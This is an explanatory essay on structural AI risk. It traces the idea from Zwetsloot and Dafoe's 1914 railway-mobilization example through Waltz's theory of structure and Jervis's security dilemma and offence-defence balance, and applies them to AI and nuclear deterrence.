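# Security dilemmas, crisis instability and the First World War in structural thinking about AI risk

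## How did railways in 1914 become an example of AI risk?

Structural risk from artificial intelligence arises when the technology changes the incentives and options of many actors, so that replacing any one of them would barely lower the risk. It can arise without any malfunction or intent to harm. The idea entered AI policy in February 2019 through Remco Zwetsloot and Allan Dafoe's *Thinking About Risks From AI*, a short essay on Lawfare, an American website about national security law and policy. Both men came from political science. Zwetsloot was a doctoral student at Yale, and Dafoe, who had earlier studied the causes of war, directed the Center for the Governance of AI at Oxford. Their historical example was the railways of Europe in 1914, which on one reading helped turn a Balkan crisis into the First World War.

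### Accidents, misuse and a longer chain of causes

By 2019 most analysts sorted the dangers of AI into two kinds, accidents and misuse. An accident is harm from a system that behaves in ways its makers did not intend, as when a self-driving car misreads the road and hits someone. Misuse is harm from a person who uses a working system for an unethical purpose, for instance by faking a video of a politician or turning a drone into a bomb that finds its own target. Engineers try to prevent accidents by making systems robust, so that they do not fail catastrophically in new circumstances, and interpretable, so that people can partly understand how they behave. The usual proposals against misuse are to review research before publication, restrict dangerous tools and punish offenders.

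Zwetsloot and Dafoe found this scheme useful but too narrow. It focuses on the last link in a chain of causes, either the person who abused the technology or the system that failed. They argued that the chain is often much longer and offers more places to intervene. A technology can also do great damage when it works as designed and nobody abuses it. *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, a later forum post written with Jess Whittlestone, gives the simple example of fossil fuels, which warm the climate without any malice or breakdown.

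### What the trains had to do with the war

The continental armies of 1914 were far larger in war than in peace, because governments trained young men and then sent them back to civilian life as reservists. Mobilization meant calling up those reservists and moving the army to its starting positions, which by 1914 was done by rail. Prussia had shown the value of doing this well in 1870. As Bruno Derrick recounts in *Railways and the mobilisation for war in 1914*, a talk for the UK National Archives, Prussia massed 462,000 soldiers on the French frontier against a French army of 270,000. A double railway line could carry twelve military trains a day in 1870 and sixty on the eve of the First World War.

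Staff officers wrote the schedules for these trains in advance, and the schedules interlocked, so a government could not easily call up half its army, or pause midway, without throwing the rest into disorder. A country that began late might find a complete enemy army at its border. Russia had thirteen lines to the enemy borderlands, against thirty-two on the German and Austro-Hungarian side. 1914-1918-Online's *Railways (Russian Empire)* (2014) puts the time Russia needed to mobilize at a month or more, at least twice that of its opponents. Russian leaders therefore had a reason to start early, which German leaders had reason to fear.

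Zwetsloot and Dafoe report the interpretation that this railway system forced leaders to make fast, all-or-nothing decisions, and so contributed to the outbreak and scope of a war that came largely from defensive choices and uncertainty. The railways worked as intended, and the damage came from what ministers and generals believed they had to do because such railways existed.

The railway example was already old when it reached AI policy. The British historian A.J.P. Taylor wrote that the war was "imposed on the statesmen of Europe by railway timetables", a line that Derrick quotes. Thomas Schelling, an American economist whose work shaped Cold War thinking about nuclear weapons, used the example in *Arms and Influence* (1966). In a passage that Isegoria's *The worst military confrontation* (2026) reproduces, Schelling describes railroads and army reserves as machinery that together made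 mobilization hard to stop once it began. Stopping was also dangerous, because a country prepared for war by the same steps it would take to start one.

Dafoe also approached AI with the world wars in mind. In a 2017 talk, he showed that the two wars account for most of the deaths in a data set of violent quarrels, from homicides to wars, and argued that anyone who wants to reduce the harm of war should first understand wars like these. He then turned to AI and listed its effect on crisis stability as an open problem. Crisis stability is the condition in which neither side gains by striking first, even when it fears that war is near.

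Zwetsloot and Dafoe note that historians and political scientists still debate how important the railways were. Derrick sets out a rival view in which the alliances between the powers caused the war and the railways were only a catalyst. David Stevenson made the title of his 1999 article on the pre-war railway race a question, *War by timetable?* This debate does little to weaken Zwetsloot and Dafoe's argument, which needs only an illustration of what a structural cause would look like, but it matters much more if a reader takes 1914 as proof that such causes start great wars.

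### Who was allied with whom

The rival view rests on a set of treaties, which Günther Kronenbitter describes in *Alliance System 1914* (2019). Germany and Austria-Hungary had been allies since 1879, each bound to help the other against a Russian attack. Italy joined them in 1882 to form the Triple Alliance. France and Russia formed their own alliance in 1894, each agreeing to fight if Germany attacked the other. Britain was closer to France and Russia than to Germany, and contemporaries called the three the Triple Entente. But Britain's agreements with France (1904) and Russia (1907) dealt with colonial disputes and did not oblige it to go to war.

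On 28 June 1914 Gavrilo Princip, a Bosnian Serb nationalist, shot Archduke Franz Ferdinand, the heir to the Austro-Hungarian throne. Austria-Hungary, with German backing, moved against Serbia, which looked to Russia for protection. By early August Germany and Austria-Hungary were fighting France, Russia and Britain, which had entered the war over the German invasion of neutral Belgium. Italy stayed neutral.

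The Franco-Russian agreement required France and Russia to mobilize all their forces at once, without consulting each other first, if any member of the Triple Alliance mobilized. On paper, then, Austro-Hungarian mobilization alone was enough to set French and Russian troop trains moving.

Kronenbitter argues that the treaties did not lead to war automatically, as if they were a second timetable. Alliances had restrained governments in earlier crises, as when Germany held Austria-Hungary back in the winter of 1912–13. In 1914, on Kronenbitter's account, leaders were readier to gamble because they doubted that their allies would stand by them. This explanation also relies on incentives, but they come from fear of isolation and have little to do with railways.

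### Would the risk fall if one person had acted differently?

Social scientists distinguish structure, the situation people face, from agency, what particular people choose to do in it. Kenneth Waltz had built a theory of international politics on structure. Zwetsloot and Dafoe use the distinction to ask whether changing one person would make a harm much less likely. Someone who thinks in terms of misuse imagines a malicious person with different motives or without access to the technology, and someone who thinks in terms of accidents imagines a more careful engineer. Either change would greatly reduce the risk. Someone who takes the structural perspective assumes that in many situations such a change would leave the risk about the same.

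They compare this to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask why the slope became so steep than what set the snow moving. The *Clarifications* post explains that many people might trigger the slide, so a policy aimed at individuals has to stop every one of them.

Applied to 1914, the test is whether a different chancellor or chief of staff, facing the same schedules and the same neighbours, would have made much the same decision. Nobody can rerun July 1914, so the test makes the meaning of "structural" clear but doesn't settle which events were structural. A historian who thinks that one minister could have stopped the war will reach a different answer.

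The *Clarifications* post describes structure as primarily a perspective on risk that overlaps with accidents and misuse, so it makes little sense to ask what share of AI risk is structural. One can ask how far incentives contribute to a given danger, and how much changing those incentives would reduce it.

A fatal crash in early 2018, involving a self-driving car that Uber was testing, shows the overlap. Commentators first blamed the car's vision system. Investigators later found that the car had detected the victim early enough for its emergency brake to prevent the crash, but that engineers had switched the brake off. According to Zwetsloot and Dafoe, the engineers feared that an oversensitive brake would make the car look worse than competitors' vehicles, and they felt pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of cutting the unit. One reader of the *Clarifications*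 post objected to listing the case as an accident at all, since the engineers must have realized that the car would be less safe. A reply accepts much of this and concludes that harm comes from malice, incompetence or incentives, often mixed together. The case is also mixed by the avalanche test, because one stubborn engineer might have prevented this death, but the next team would have faced the same commercial pressure.

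### From timetables to submarines

The Uber crash illustrates how existing competition can make AI more dangerous. Zwetsloot and Dafoe are equally interested in the reverse, where AI changes the situation that decision-makers face. Their main example is nuclear deterrence, which means discouraging an attack by making the attacker expect to lose more than it gains. Between nuclear powers, deterrence depends on second-strike capability, the ability to survive an attack and still inflict unacceptable damage on the attacker. Missile-carrying submarines and mobile launchers provide this capability because they are hard to find.

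Better analysis of sensor data could make them easier to find. In the interview *Allan Dafoe on trying to prepare the world* (Wiblin and Harris, 2018), Dafoe listed this among four extreme dangers that could arise without further scientific progress in AI, if governments just added data, sensors and computing power. Hypersonic missiles would make the danger worse by leaving less time to decide whether to retaliate.

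A government that fears for its forces has a reason to escalate first in a crisis, even if it only wants to be safe. AI would have made the resulting war more likely even if no AI system were used in it. The argument has the same form as the one about railways, with submarines in place of trains. Zwetsloot and Dafoe write that the plausibility of the scenario "remains to be seen".

They do stress that such problems are harder to solve between countries than within one. Inside a country, legislatures, agencies and courts can change the incentives for everyone at once, for example by making all car companies liable for crashes. No authority above states can do the same for armies. As an example, they cite Bob Work, a former US deputy secretary of defense, who said the United States would pursue autonomous weapons only if its adversaries did so and gained an advantage by operating at machine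 speed.

### Old questions for a new technology

Zwetsloot and Dafoe suggest a handful of questions to ask of any technology, and each has an older idea behind it.

- **Does it blur defence and attack?** This is distinguishability, which the political scientist Robert Jervis made central to the security dilemma in 1978. In a security dilemma, the steps one state takes to be safer make others less safe, whatever its intentions. Mobilization by rail is a good example, since the same trains served both purposes.
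- **Does it create dual-use capabilities that spread easily?** Behind this lies research on the diffusion of military power, the subject of a 2010 book by Michael Horowitz, and the early efforts to control nuclear technology. American planners after 1945 hoped to single out the steps in nuclear production that were dangerous in themselves. Dafoe doubts that AI offers such a neat division, because a system built for a harmless task can often do a harmful one.
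- **Does it add to uncertainty or misunderstanding?** The older idea is inadvertent war, a war that no government wanted when the crisis began.
- **Does it set private gain against public harm, or safety against performance?** Economists call a cost that falls on outsiders an externality.
- **Does it make competition look winner-take-all?** Here the models are arms races and patent races, in which the first to arrive takes most of the prize.

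Most of these ideas were already in Dafoe's *AI Governance* (2018), a research agenda whose questions include whether AI will favour attackers or defenders and whether it will reward whoever moves first. It also lists inadvertent great-power war as one of four sources of catastrophe. Later work draws on the same literature. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) cites both Jervis and Horowitz, and *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) describes a 2022 model that combines the security dilemma of nuclear arms races with the economics of patent races.

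The category of structural risk has changed more than the ideas in it. Dafoe's slides *AI Strategy, Policy, and Governance* (2019) list eight structural sources of risk, and the same eight items appear earlier in the slides as reasons why AI will be hard to govern. Competitive incentives plainly belong on a list of structural causes, but it is hard to see what another item, "highly technical", has to do with incentives. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) puts "systemic" risks third, after misuse and misalignment (AI systems that pursue the wrong goals), and uses the term for effects that emerge as AI becomes part of larger social, economic and political systems. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) places the competitive part of the argument under market failures, because companies that invest heavily in reducing risk may lose ground to companies that put speed first.

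*Ten Hard Problems in Artificial Intelligence We Must Get Right* (2024) uses another technology from before 1914 as a warning. Its example is the dreadnought, a heavily armoured battleship that set off a naval arms race.

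## What did "structure" mean in international relations?

The word "structure" came to AI policy from an older argument about the causes of war. In the spring of 1951 Kenneth Waltz, a graduate student at Columbia University, was reading for an oral examination in international relations. The authors on the list kept contradicting one another, and Waltz saw that they were looking for the causes of war in three different places. He noted the three on a sheet of paper, then developed the note into a dissertation and later the book *Man, the State and War* (1959).

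Waltz called human nature, the internal make-up of states, and anarchy the first, second and third "images" of international relations. Anarchy here means the absence of any authority above states that could enforce agreements or protect them.

### Why decent states might still fight

Waltz uses the seventeenth-century philosopher Spinoza as his example of someone who blamed war on human nature. Spinoza held that people would live in harmony if they followed reason, but that they fight because passion usually overrules it. Woodrow Wilson, the American president during the First World War, thought the cause lay in the make-up of states. He expected democracies to keep the peace because their governments would reflect what their peoples wanted.

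An explanation based on anarchy does not depend on bad people or bad governments. Someone attacked by thieves on Main Street can hope that the police will stop them or recover the loot, so most people do not carry arms. States have no police to call, so each must provide for its own safety, and others have to take its actions into account. Waltz took the idea mainly from Jean-Jacques Rousseau, whose stag hunt parable shows hungry men failing to cooperate even though they would all gain by it.

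Waltz saw a similar pressure in business. In 1955 Harlow Curtice, the president of General Motors, told a Senate committee that the company could keep its place only by competing as aggressively as possible. He recalled a firm that had sold more than half of all American cars for four years in the early 1920s and still could not hold off its rivals.

Each explanation suggests a remedy: better people, better states or a world government. Waltz thought all three were utopian. A world government would end international war by definition, but an ineffective one would have civil wars, and the attempt to create one might be deadly. Waltz also thought that no single explanation was enough, because people and governments supply the motives for war, while anarchy determines what those motives can lead to.

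### What permits a war and what starts it

To connect the three, Waltz distinguished permissive causes from immediate ones. Wanting a million dollars does not make someone rob a bank, but if banks were easier to rob, more people who want a million dollars would try. Weak law enforcement is a permissive cause because it allows robberies to happen. The immediate causes are a particular robber's greed, boldness and contempt for the rules.

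Waltz distinguishes the immediate cause of a war from its permissive cause. If one state attacks another to take something it wants, the immediate cause is that desire, and the permissive cause is that nothing prevents the attacker from risking war. Waltz sums up Rousseau's argument as "wars occur because there is nothing to prevent them".

In July 1914 the immediate causes included the murder of Franz Ferdinand and Austria-Hungary's decision to punish Serbia for it. The permissive cause was that no authority could make Austria-Hungary accept a ruling on the murder or guarantee Serbia's safety during an investigation. The writer A.A. Milne had attributed the war's ten million deaths to Austria-Hungary's wish to avenge one archduke. Waltz thought this explanation misleading, because if the quarrel over the archduke did not by itself produce the war, settling it would not have removed the danger.

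The two kinds of cause are most closely linked in what is now called preventive war, in which a state attacks because it fears that the balance of power will shift against it. This fear is an immediate cause, but it comes from anarchy, since a state that could count on protection would have less reason to worry about a neighbour's growth. Waltz used the First World War as an extended example of this effect.

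A permissive cause cannot explain timing. Europe was as anarchic in 1913, when the great powers were at peace with one another, as in 1914. Waltz accepted that anarchy explains why war may come at any moment, but not why a particular war did. *Understanding Man, the State, and War* (2009), a journal article that re-examines Waltz's book, identifies conceptual and logical errors in how he arrives at the third image, and traces them partly to the difficulty of fitting the three images together.

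### What each level of analysis distorts

Two years after Waltz's book, J. David Singer (1961), also an American political scientist, complained in *The Level-of-Analysis Problem in International Relations* that scholars moved between individuals, pressure groups, nations and the whole international system as convenient. He wanted them to choose a level deliberately and understand the drawbacks of their choice.

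Ways of studying international relations were compared to map projections. A Mercator projection distorts the globe more towards the poles and a polar projection distorts it more towards the equator, but both are useful. A scholar who studies the whole system can see patterns that nobody sees from inside one country, such as how coalitions form and dissolve. But this scholar will tend to exaggerate the system's effect on states and underestimate their effect on it, and may end up treating states like billiard balls, as if they were all alike and nothing inside them mattered.

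Studying states one by one restores the detail but exaggerates their differences. Singer noted that it can also lead scholars to attribute virtues to their own nation and vices to its adversaries. He saw this in American textbooks published after 1945, which were preoccupied with the Soviet Union.

Both warnings apply to 1914 and to AI. Someone who begins with Europe's two blocs will tend to see ministers as controlled by them, and someone who reads only German papers will tend to find the cause in Berlin. Similarly, an analyst of AI who asks, with Zwetsloot and Dafoe, why the slope became steep enough for an avalanche has already turned away from whoever triggered it.

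Waltz also began by speaking of "levels of analysis" but came to prefer "image". In a 2001 preface, Waltz explained that people who think in levels easily come to believe they may choose whichever level they like. Waltz thought an image of the whole system lets one see all three levels.

### The narrower structure of 1979

Waltz later admitted that *Man, the State and War* did not contain a theory of international politics. He presented one in *Theory of International Politics* (1979), where he defined the structure of a political system by asking three questions about it.

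1. How are its parts arranged? Inside a country some offices command others, while among states there is anarchy.
2. Do the parts do different jobs? Inside a country courts, legislatures and armies do. States all do much the same things for themselves, so this question drops out for international politics.
3. How is power distributed among the parts? In practice this means counting the great powers.

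In this theory, structure consists of anarchy and the distribution of power. It excludes forms of government, ideologies, leaders' characters and even alliances. The theory became known as neorealism or structural realism, to distinguish it from an older realism that put more weight on the human drive for power.

Waltz's *The Origins of War in Neorealist Theory* (1988) explains why a structural theory sets aside the particular features of states. Tribes, petty principalities, empires, nations and street gangs have all fought wars, so no feature peculiar to one of them can explain why war recurs. Many historians blamed the First World War on two closely balanced coalitions, and many blamed the Second on the failure of some states to form a coalition in time. Waltz argued that when the supposed causes vary so much and the outcome does not, some constant cause must also be at work.

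Waltz compared his theory to the economics of markets. An economist can predict that firms in a competitive market will behave differently from a monopoly without knowing anything about their managers. Waltz likewise assumed that states want at least to survive, and worked out how they must compete and adjust to do so. Hans Morgenthau, the leading realist of the previous generation, was fond of Pascal's remark that a shorter nose on Cleopatra would have changed the history of the world, and asked how anyone could make a system out of that. Waltz agreed that no one could. His theory covered recurring patterns, and he left such accidents to the explanation of particular wars.

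The distribution of power does allow some predictions about when war is more likely. Waltz argued that a world of two great powers is safer than a world of five or so, and 1914 is one of his main examples. The partners in each alliance were roughly equal, so none could control the others or do without them. If Austria-Hungary marched, Germany had to follow, because its ally's collapse would have left it alone in the middle of Europe. In 1956, by contrast, when Britain and France attacked Egypt over the Suez Canal, the United States could disown the venture and put financial pressure on Britain because it depended on its allies far less than they depended on it.

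The phrase "had to follow" is too strong, because Germany had held its ally back in 1912–13, when Europe had the same great powers and the same two alliances. Structure in Waltz's sense may explain why German leaders saw disadvantages in restraining their ally, but it cannot explain why they did so in 1912–13 and refused to in 1914.

### Where the railways and the submarines belong

Waltz did not count military technology as part of structure. Nuclear weapons are the clearest example. Waltz believed they had brought the probability of major war between the states that have them close to zero, yet described this as a change "at the unit level", meaning the level of individual states. Anarchy and the competition between armed states remained, but their consequences were much weaker because some states now had nuclear weapons.

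Zwetsloot and Dafoe use "structure" more broadly than Waltz, for whatever incentives people face. On Waltz's definition, railway timetables were not structural, and neither are AI systems that help a navy find submarines. AI would change structure in his sense only by changing which states are great powers, for example if one country gained a decisive lead over all the others. Zwetsloot and Dafoe also include the career worries of Uber's engineers, whereas in Waltz's comparison with economics, structure corresponds to competition between firms, not to what happens inside them.

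Waltz's 1959 bank robbery example fits the newer usage of "structure" better than his 1979 theory does. A drill that opens any safe would have much the same effect as dismissing half the police, since both make robbery easier for everyone who might be tempted. Waltz recognized that technology works like this. In his essay on the origins of war, he cites Jervis and states that weapons that make defence easier and attack harder lower the likelihood of war. The disagreement is about where technology belongs in the theory. It matters in practice because hardly anyone expects to abolish anarchy, but if weapons and the rules about them also count as structure, some of the structure can be negotiated.

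Glenn Snyder gave technology a more central place in *Process Variables in Neorealist Theory* (1996), which aimed to make neorealism explain more without becoming unwieldy. Snyder introduced the term "structural modifiers" for factors, such as military technology, norms and institutions, that do not belong to any single state and that Waltz's definition of structure leaves out. These factors alter how anarchy and the distribution of power affect what states do. Snyder treated alignments and conflicts between particular states separately, as relationships through which structure influences behaviour. The railways of 1914 would therefore be structural modifiers and the treaties would be relationships, though both would shape how anarchy influenced the decisions of July 1914.

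Stephen Van Evera's *Causes of War* (1999) treated technology as part of structure. It distinguished the gross structure of power, meaning how much each state has overall, from its fine-grained structure, meaning what the power can be used for. The fine-grained structure includes how easy conquest is, how much a state gains by moving first, how quickly the balance between states shifts, and how much conquered resources help a state conquer more. Van Evera argued that these matter more for war than the number of great powers, and that leaders' mistakes about them matter most. Zwetsloot and Dafoe's questions about attack and defence, and about contests that look winner-take-all, closely resemble the items on this list.

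Van Evera's last point is a problem for any structural argument. If leaders act on their beliefs about technology, and those beliefs are often wrong, the real incentives explain less than they seem to. A better-informed general staff facing the same weapons might have chosen differently.

### Does anarchy leave states a choice?

Waltz's critics objected that structure leaves too much unexplained. Anarchy is compatible with both war and long peace, and states in similar positions often behave differently. Graham Allison's work on the Cuban Missile Crisis looks inside governments for the reasons. Waltz had written that the Cold War would last as long as the two-power structure that produced it, but US-Soviet relations thawed in the late 1980s, while the Soviet Union was still a superpower. Waltz replied in 2000 that the prediction had held, since the Cold War ended only when the two-power world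 disappeared. This is hard to reconcile with the order of events unless the two-power world began to disappear with the Soviet Union's economic decline, as many structuralists hold.

Alexander Wendt raised a more radical objection in *Anarchy Is What States Make of It* (1992), arguing that distrust and self-reliance do not follow from anarchy. States learn them from how they treat one another. Canada and Cuba see American military power differently, although both are weak neighbours of the United States, and British missiles do not alarm Americans the way Soviet missiles did. The distribution of power is the same whether a neighbour is a friend or an enemy, so a government cannot use it to tell which it is dealing with.

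Wendt asked readers to imagine two actors meeting for the first time. One makes a gesture, and the other has to guess what it means and respond. If they repeat threatening gestures often enough, they become enemies, each with good evidence that the other is dangerous. If they begin differently, they may come to see their safety as shared. On this view, states sustain the structure through their actions and can change it. Wendt pointed to the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev, who tried to end the confrontation with the West partly through one-sided concessions.

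Structuralists have a strong reply. Waltz had written in 1986 that structures "shape and shove" and that states can resist them. The theory therefore never required every state to behave alike, only that states which ignore the pressure tend to suffer for it. One aggressive state among many peaceful ones is enough to make the others arm, and no state can be certain that such a neighbour will never appear. Waltz had already argued in 1959 that peace under anarchy would be reliable only if every state wanted no more than its own preservation and could count on all the others to go on wanting no more than that.

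Wendt took the argument about the single aggressor seriously, but answered that the aggressor's effect depends on when it appears. States that already think of their security as shared may meet the threat together and remain on good terms. Wendt also granted that a system of mutual suspicion, once established, can be very hard to leave, because a government that relaxes first may suffer for it. That concession narrows the practical difference between the two positions. By 1914 the great powers had been through decades of crises and had drawn up war plans against one another, and a minister who agreed with Wendt would still have had to judge what the Russian army was about to do.

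## How can states that want only safety threaten each other?

A minister judging a neighbour's army can count its soldiers and guns, but has to guess what its government intends to do with them, now and in ten years. Around 1950 two scholars saw that this uncertainty could make enemies of states that wanted only to be left alone. John Herz, a political scientist who had left Germany for the United States, named the problem the security dilemma in *Idealist Internationalism and the Security Dilemma* (1950). The English historian Herbert Butterfield described a very similar problem, which he called "Hobbesian fear" after the philosopher Thomas Hobbes, who thought that people with no ruler over them would live in constant fear of one another.

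Herz traced the security dilemma to anarchy nine years before Waltz's book. A group that gathers power to protect itself makes its neighbours less secure, so they gather power too, and none of them ends up safer.

Butterfield was more interested in the minds of leaders, who know that they mean no harm but forget that foreigners cannot see this. When the foreigners arm in response, the leaders take it for hostility. In *History and Human Relations* (1951), Butterfield argued that leaders and diplomats could not overcome this suspicion. Herz disagreed. According to *'To put oneself into the other fellow's place'* (2008), a journal article about the two men's ideas, Herz thought that the superpowers could ease their competition if they understood the dilemma. After the Cold War, he grew disillusioned about the United States' ability to do so.

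### Why a navy is different from bars on the window

In *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, Jervis (1978) set out to explain why the dilemma is severe in some periods and mild in others. Inside a country, people can usually protect themselves without alarming anyone, for example by putting bars on their windows or moving to a safer neighbourhood. States often cannot. Britain needed a navy large enough to keep its shipping lanes open, but a navy of that size could also raid other countries' coasts, stop their trade and cut off their colonies.

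When Germany began to build a powerful fleet before the First World War, the British foreign secretary, Sir Edward Grey, told King Edward VII that the two navies were not comparable. If the German fleet became superior, he argued, the German army could conquer Britain, but no naval victory would bring the British any nearer to Berlin. Jervis considers Grey's view half right, since Germany did build its fleet against Britain, but thinks the British overlooked how easily they could seize German colonies and trade in any quarrel.

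Jervis also quotes a 1903 British army memo by W.G. Nicholson about building a railway to Seistan, a region on the border between Persia and Afghanistan, where Russia might build a line too. Nicholson reasoned that Britain would gain a considerable defensive advantage if it built alone, and that Russia would gain a considerable offensive one if it built alone. If both built, the advantages would cancel out, and Britain would have spent a good deal of money to be no better off. He still favoured building, because that was much better than letting Russia build alone. He never mentioned that neither country might build, which would have left the balance just as even at no cost. He also assumed that a British railway was defensive and a Russian one offensive.

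### How much trust does restraint need?

The hunters in Rousseau's stag hunt, a parable Waltz had used to explain anarchy, face a similar choice. They would all rather share a stag than catch a rabbit. But if one of them runs after a rabbit, the stag escapes and those still at their posts get nothing. Jervis treats disarmament as the stag and arming as the rabbit. He only ranks the outcomes, but giving them numbers lets us work out how much trust restraint requires. The table shows what one state gains in the stag hunt and in the prisoner's dilemma, where one number is different.

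| What the two states do | Stag hunt | Prisoner's dilemma |
|---|---|---|
| Both show restraint | 4 | 4 |
| This state arms and the other does not | 3 | 5 |
| Both arm | 2 | 2 |
| The other arms and this state does not | 0 | 0 |

Suppose a government in the stag hunt believes the other will show restraint with probability *p*. Restraint is worth 4*p* on average and arming is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + *p*, so restraint is better only if *p* is more than two-thirds. A government that puts the chance at 60 per cent will arm, even though it would most like neither side to arm. If the other government suspects this, it will arm too, and each will confirm the other's suspicions.

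In the prisoner's dilemma, arming alone is worth 5 and mutual restraint is worth 4. If *p* is the probability that the rival shows restraint, arming is worth 2 + 3*p* on average and restraint is worth 4*p*. Restraint is better only if *p* is greater than 2, which is impossible for a probability, so a government does better by arming even when it is certain of its rival's restraint. Both governments therefore arm and get 2 each, although both could have had 4.

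In the stag hunt a state arms only out of fear, so reassurance can be enough to stop it. In the prisoner's dilemma it also arms for gain, so something has to deter cheating. Jervis notes that repetition can do this. Suppose each side shows restraint until the other arms, and then arms for good. A state that arms today gets 5 once and 2 in every later round, while one that holds back gets 4 each time. Restraint is the better choice as long as the chance of another round is always more than one in three. Jervis recommends inspections, so that each side can check on the other, and splitting large bargains into small steps, so that neither loses much if the other cheats. The reasoning fails if a single betrayal can destroy a state, because a conquered government cannot retaliate.

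Jervis thinks the security dilemma depends most on how much a state would suffer if it were caught unarmed. If being caught unarmed were no worse than an ordinary arms race (a payoff of 2 instead of 0 in the stag hunt), restraint would be the better choice at any level of trust above zero. If it meant destruction (a payoff of, say, −6), a government would need to be almost 90 per cent sure that its rival would also show restraint. After the Napoleonic Wars Britain, an island with stable politics, could wait until an aggressor had shown its intentions. Austria had strong powers on its borders and feared that foreign revolutions would spread, so waiting that long would have put it in grave danger. It claimed a right to supervise the internal affairs of its weaker neighbours, which Britain rejected.

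Jervis found the same logic in a 1970s proposal to guarantee white Rhodesians a fair price for their property if they emigrated. The guarantee could have persuaded more of them to stay, because nobody would have needed to leave before prices collapsed.

Making war more terrible also encourages restraint, but only up to a point. If war becomes the worst outcome for both states, even worse than giving way, they are in a game of chicken, where each can try to win by convincing the other that it will not back down.

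### Is attack easier than defence, and can anyone tell them apart?

Jervis argued that whether one state's safety has to come at another's expense depends mainly on two variables. The first is the offence–defence balance, which is how easy it is to attack successfully compared with defending. The second is distinguishability, which is whether outsiders can tell preparations for defence from preparations for attack.

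The balance between offence and defence affects both arms spending and crises. Suppose that one dollar spent on defence offsets two dollars that a rival spends on attack. If the rival spends an extra 100 dollars, a state can restore its safety with 50, the rival can answer that with 25, and the race dies out. If defence costs twice as much as attack, the state must spend 200 dollars to offset the same 100, its next reply must be larger still, and the race accelerates. In a crisis, the balance depends on whether a state would do better with its existing forces by striking or by waiting.

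The balance between attack and defence depends mostly on geography and technology. Oceans and mountains slow attackers down. The British statesman Arthur Balfour valued Afghanistan as an obstacle because it had few roads and no railways that a Russian army could use to reach India. States can also create obstacles. Russia built its railways to a broader gauge than its neighbours', which made invasion harder in either direction. In 1922 Japan accepted a navy three-fifths the size of the American one, and the United States agreed not to fortify its islands in the western Pacific. As a result, Japan's fleet would be too weak to win far from home, and the American fleet would have to cross the ocean without secure bases.

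It is harder to tell offensive weapons from defensive ones. At the disarmament talks between the world wars, the Spanish diplomat Salvador de Madariaga objected that a weapon is offensive or defensive "according to which end of it you are looking at". Jervis accepts that no simple definition works, but thinks that some cases are clear enough. A fortress can't cross a border, and a militia that fights well only on its own soil is little use in an invasion. Most governments at the talks agreed that heavy tanks and mobile heavy guns were especially useful to an attacker.

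Even weapons that seem clearly offensive or defensive can mislead other states about their owner's intentions. Anti-aircraft weapons seem purely defensive, since they have to wait for the enemy to come to them, but Egypt could not have attacked Israel in 1973 without them. Hitler built fortifications in the west partly to stop France from coming to the rescue of countries in the east. And a peaceful state may want offensive weapons to recapture lost territory, for instance, or to help an ally on the far side of an enemy.

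When offensive weapons can be told apart from defensive ones, however, peaceful states can recognize one another. They also get a warning when a neighbour starts buying offensive weapons, and they can agree to ban those weapons.

### Four worlds

Jervis combined the two variables into four possible worlds.

| | Attack is easier | Defence is easier |
|---|---|---|
| **The two look alike** | Doubly dangerous | A milder security dilemma |
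| **The two look different** | No security dilemma, but aggression can succeed | Doubly stable |

The doubly dangerous world is the worst for peaceful states, because they have to buy the same weapons as an aggressor and have reason to use them first. Jervis's nearest example is Europe before 1914, whose leaders wrongly believed that attackers had a large advantage. A nuclear example would be two states that rely on vulnerable missiles aimed at each other's missiles. A missile carrying several warheads that can hit separate targets may destroy several enemy missiles on the ground.

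Jervis thinks most periods of history belong to the world in which defence is easier than attack but looks much like it. Fortresses usually gave the defender an advantage, but the armies and mobile guns that supported them could also advance. In this world, a state can often be safe with fewer weapons than its rival. Each increase in one side's strength still worries the other, but less than it reassures the side that makes it. Missiles with a single warhead would produce the same situation if their silos were so strong that destroying one took more than one attacking missile. A successful first strike would then use up more missiles than it destroyed.

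Jervis had only a hypothetical example of a world in which attack is easier than defence but looks different from it. Both sides would keep their missiles on submarines and be good at finding each other's submarines. The missiles would be for retaliation and the search equipment for attack, so a government could reassure its rival by doing without the search equipment. Jervis doubted it would be that simple, because navies also hunt submarines to protect merchant ships, and leaders who know they would never start a war may not see why their search for submarines frightens anyone. If better analysis of sensor data made submarines easier to find, as in Zwetsloot and Dafoe's scenario, it would push nuclear powers towards this world.

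When nobody can find the missile submarines, the world is doubly stable. Neither side's missiles threaten the other's, so each can build as many as it likes without the other needing to respond, and both can have second-strike capability at once. Jervis thought Europe could have been doubly stable in the first decade of the twentieth century if its leaders had understood their weapons. France and Germany could both have made their frontiers very hard to cross.

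In the nuclear examples, "offensive" and "defensive" swap their ordinary meanings. A system that protects cities from missiles counts as offensive, because a government that no longer fears retaliation can threaten others more freely. This was one reason the United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty limiting anti-missile defences in 1972.

### Can anyone measure the balance?

Jervis admitted that the theory does not easily explain how the great powers avoided war in a series of crises before 1914. It is also hard to tell whether a technology favours attackers or defenders, even after it has been used in battle. The first studies of the 1973 Arab–Israeli war concluded that cheap anti-tank and anti-aircraft missiles had restored the defence's advantage, but later work cast doubt on this, and Jervis left the question open. The political scientist Quincy Wright classed the nineteenth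 century as a period when heavy mobile artillery favoured attackers, although the American Civil War did not fit this pattern. The judgement is harder still for technologies with a shorter record in war, such as AI.

Jack Levy found in *The Offensive/Defensive Balance of Military Technology* (1984) that scholars used the idea of an offensive/defensive balance in several senses, including the ease of taking territory, the character of weapons, and the advantage of striking first. He concluded that the concept was too vague to be useful for building theories.

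Van Evera (1998), in *Offense, Defense, and the Causes of War*, broadened the concept, arguing that war is "far more likely when conquest is easy" and that technology, military doctrine, geography, domestic politics and diplomacy can all make it easy. Critics replied that such a broad balance is impossible to measure. Lynn-Jones (2001), in *Does Offense-Defense Theory Have a Future?*, reports that they also thought it made the main prediction nearly circular. If "easy conquest" includes everything that makes attacking worthwhile, it is no surprise that wars follow.

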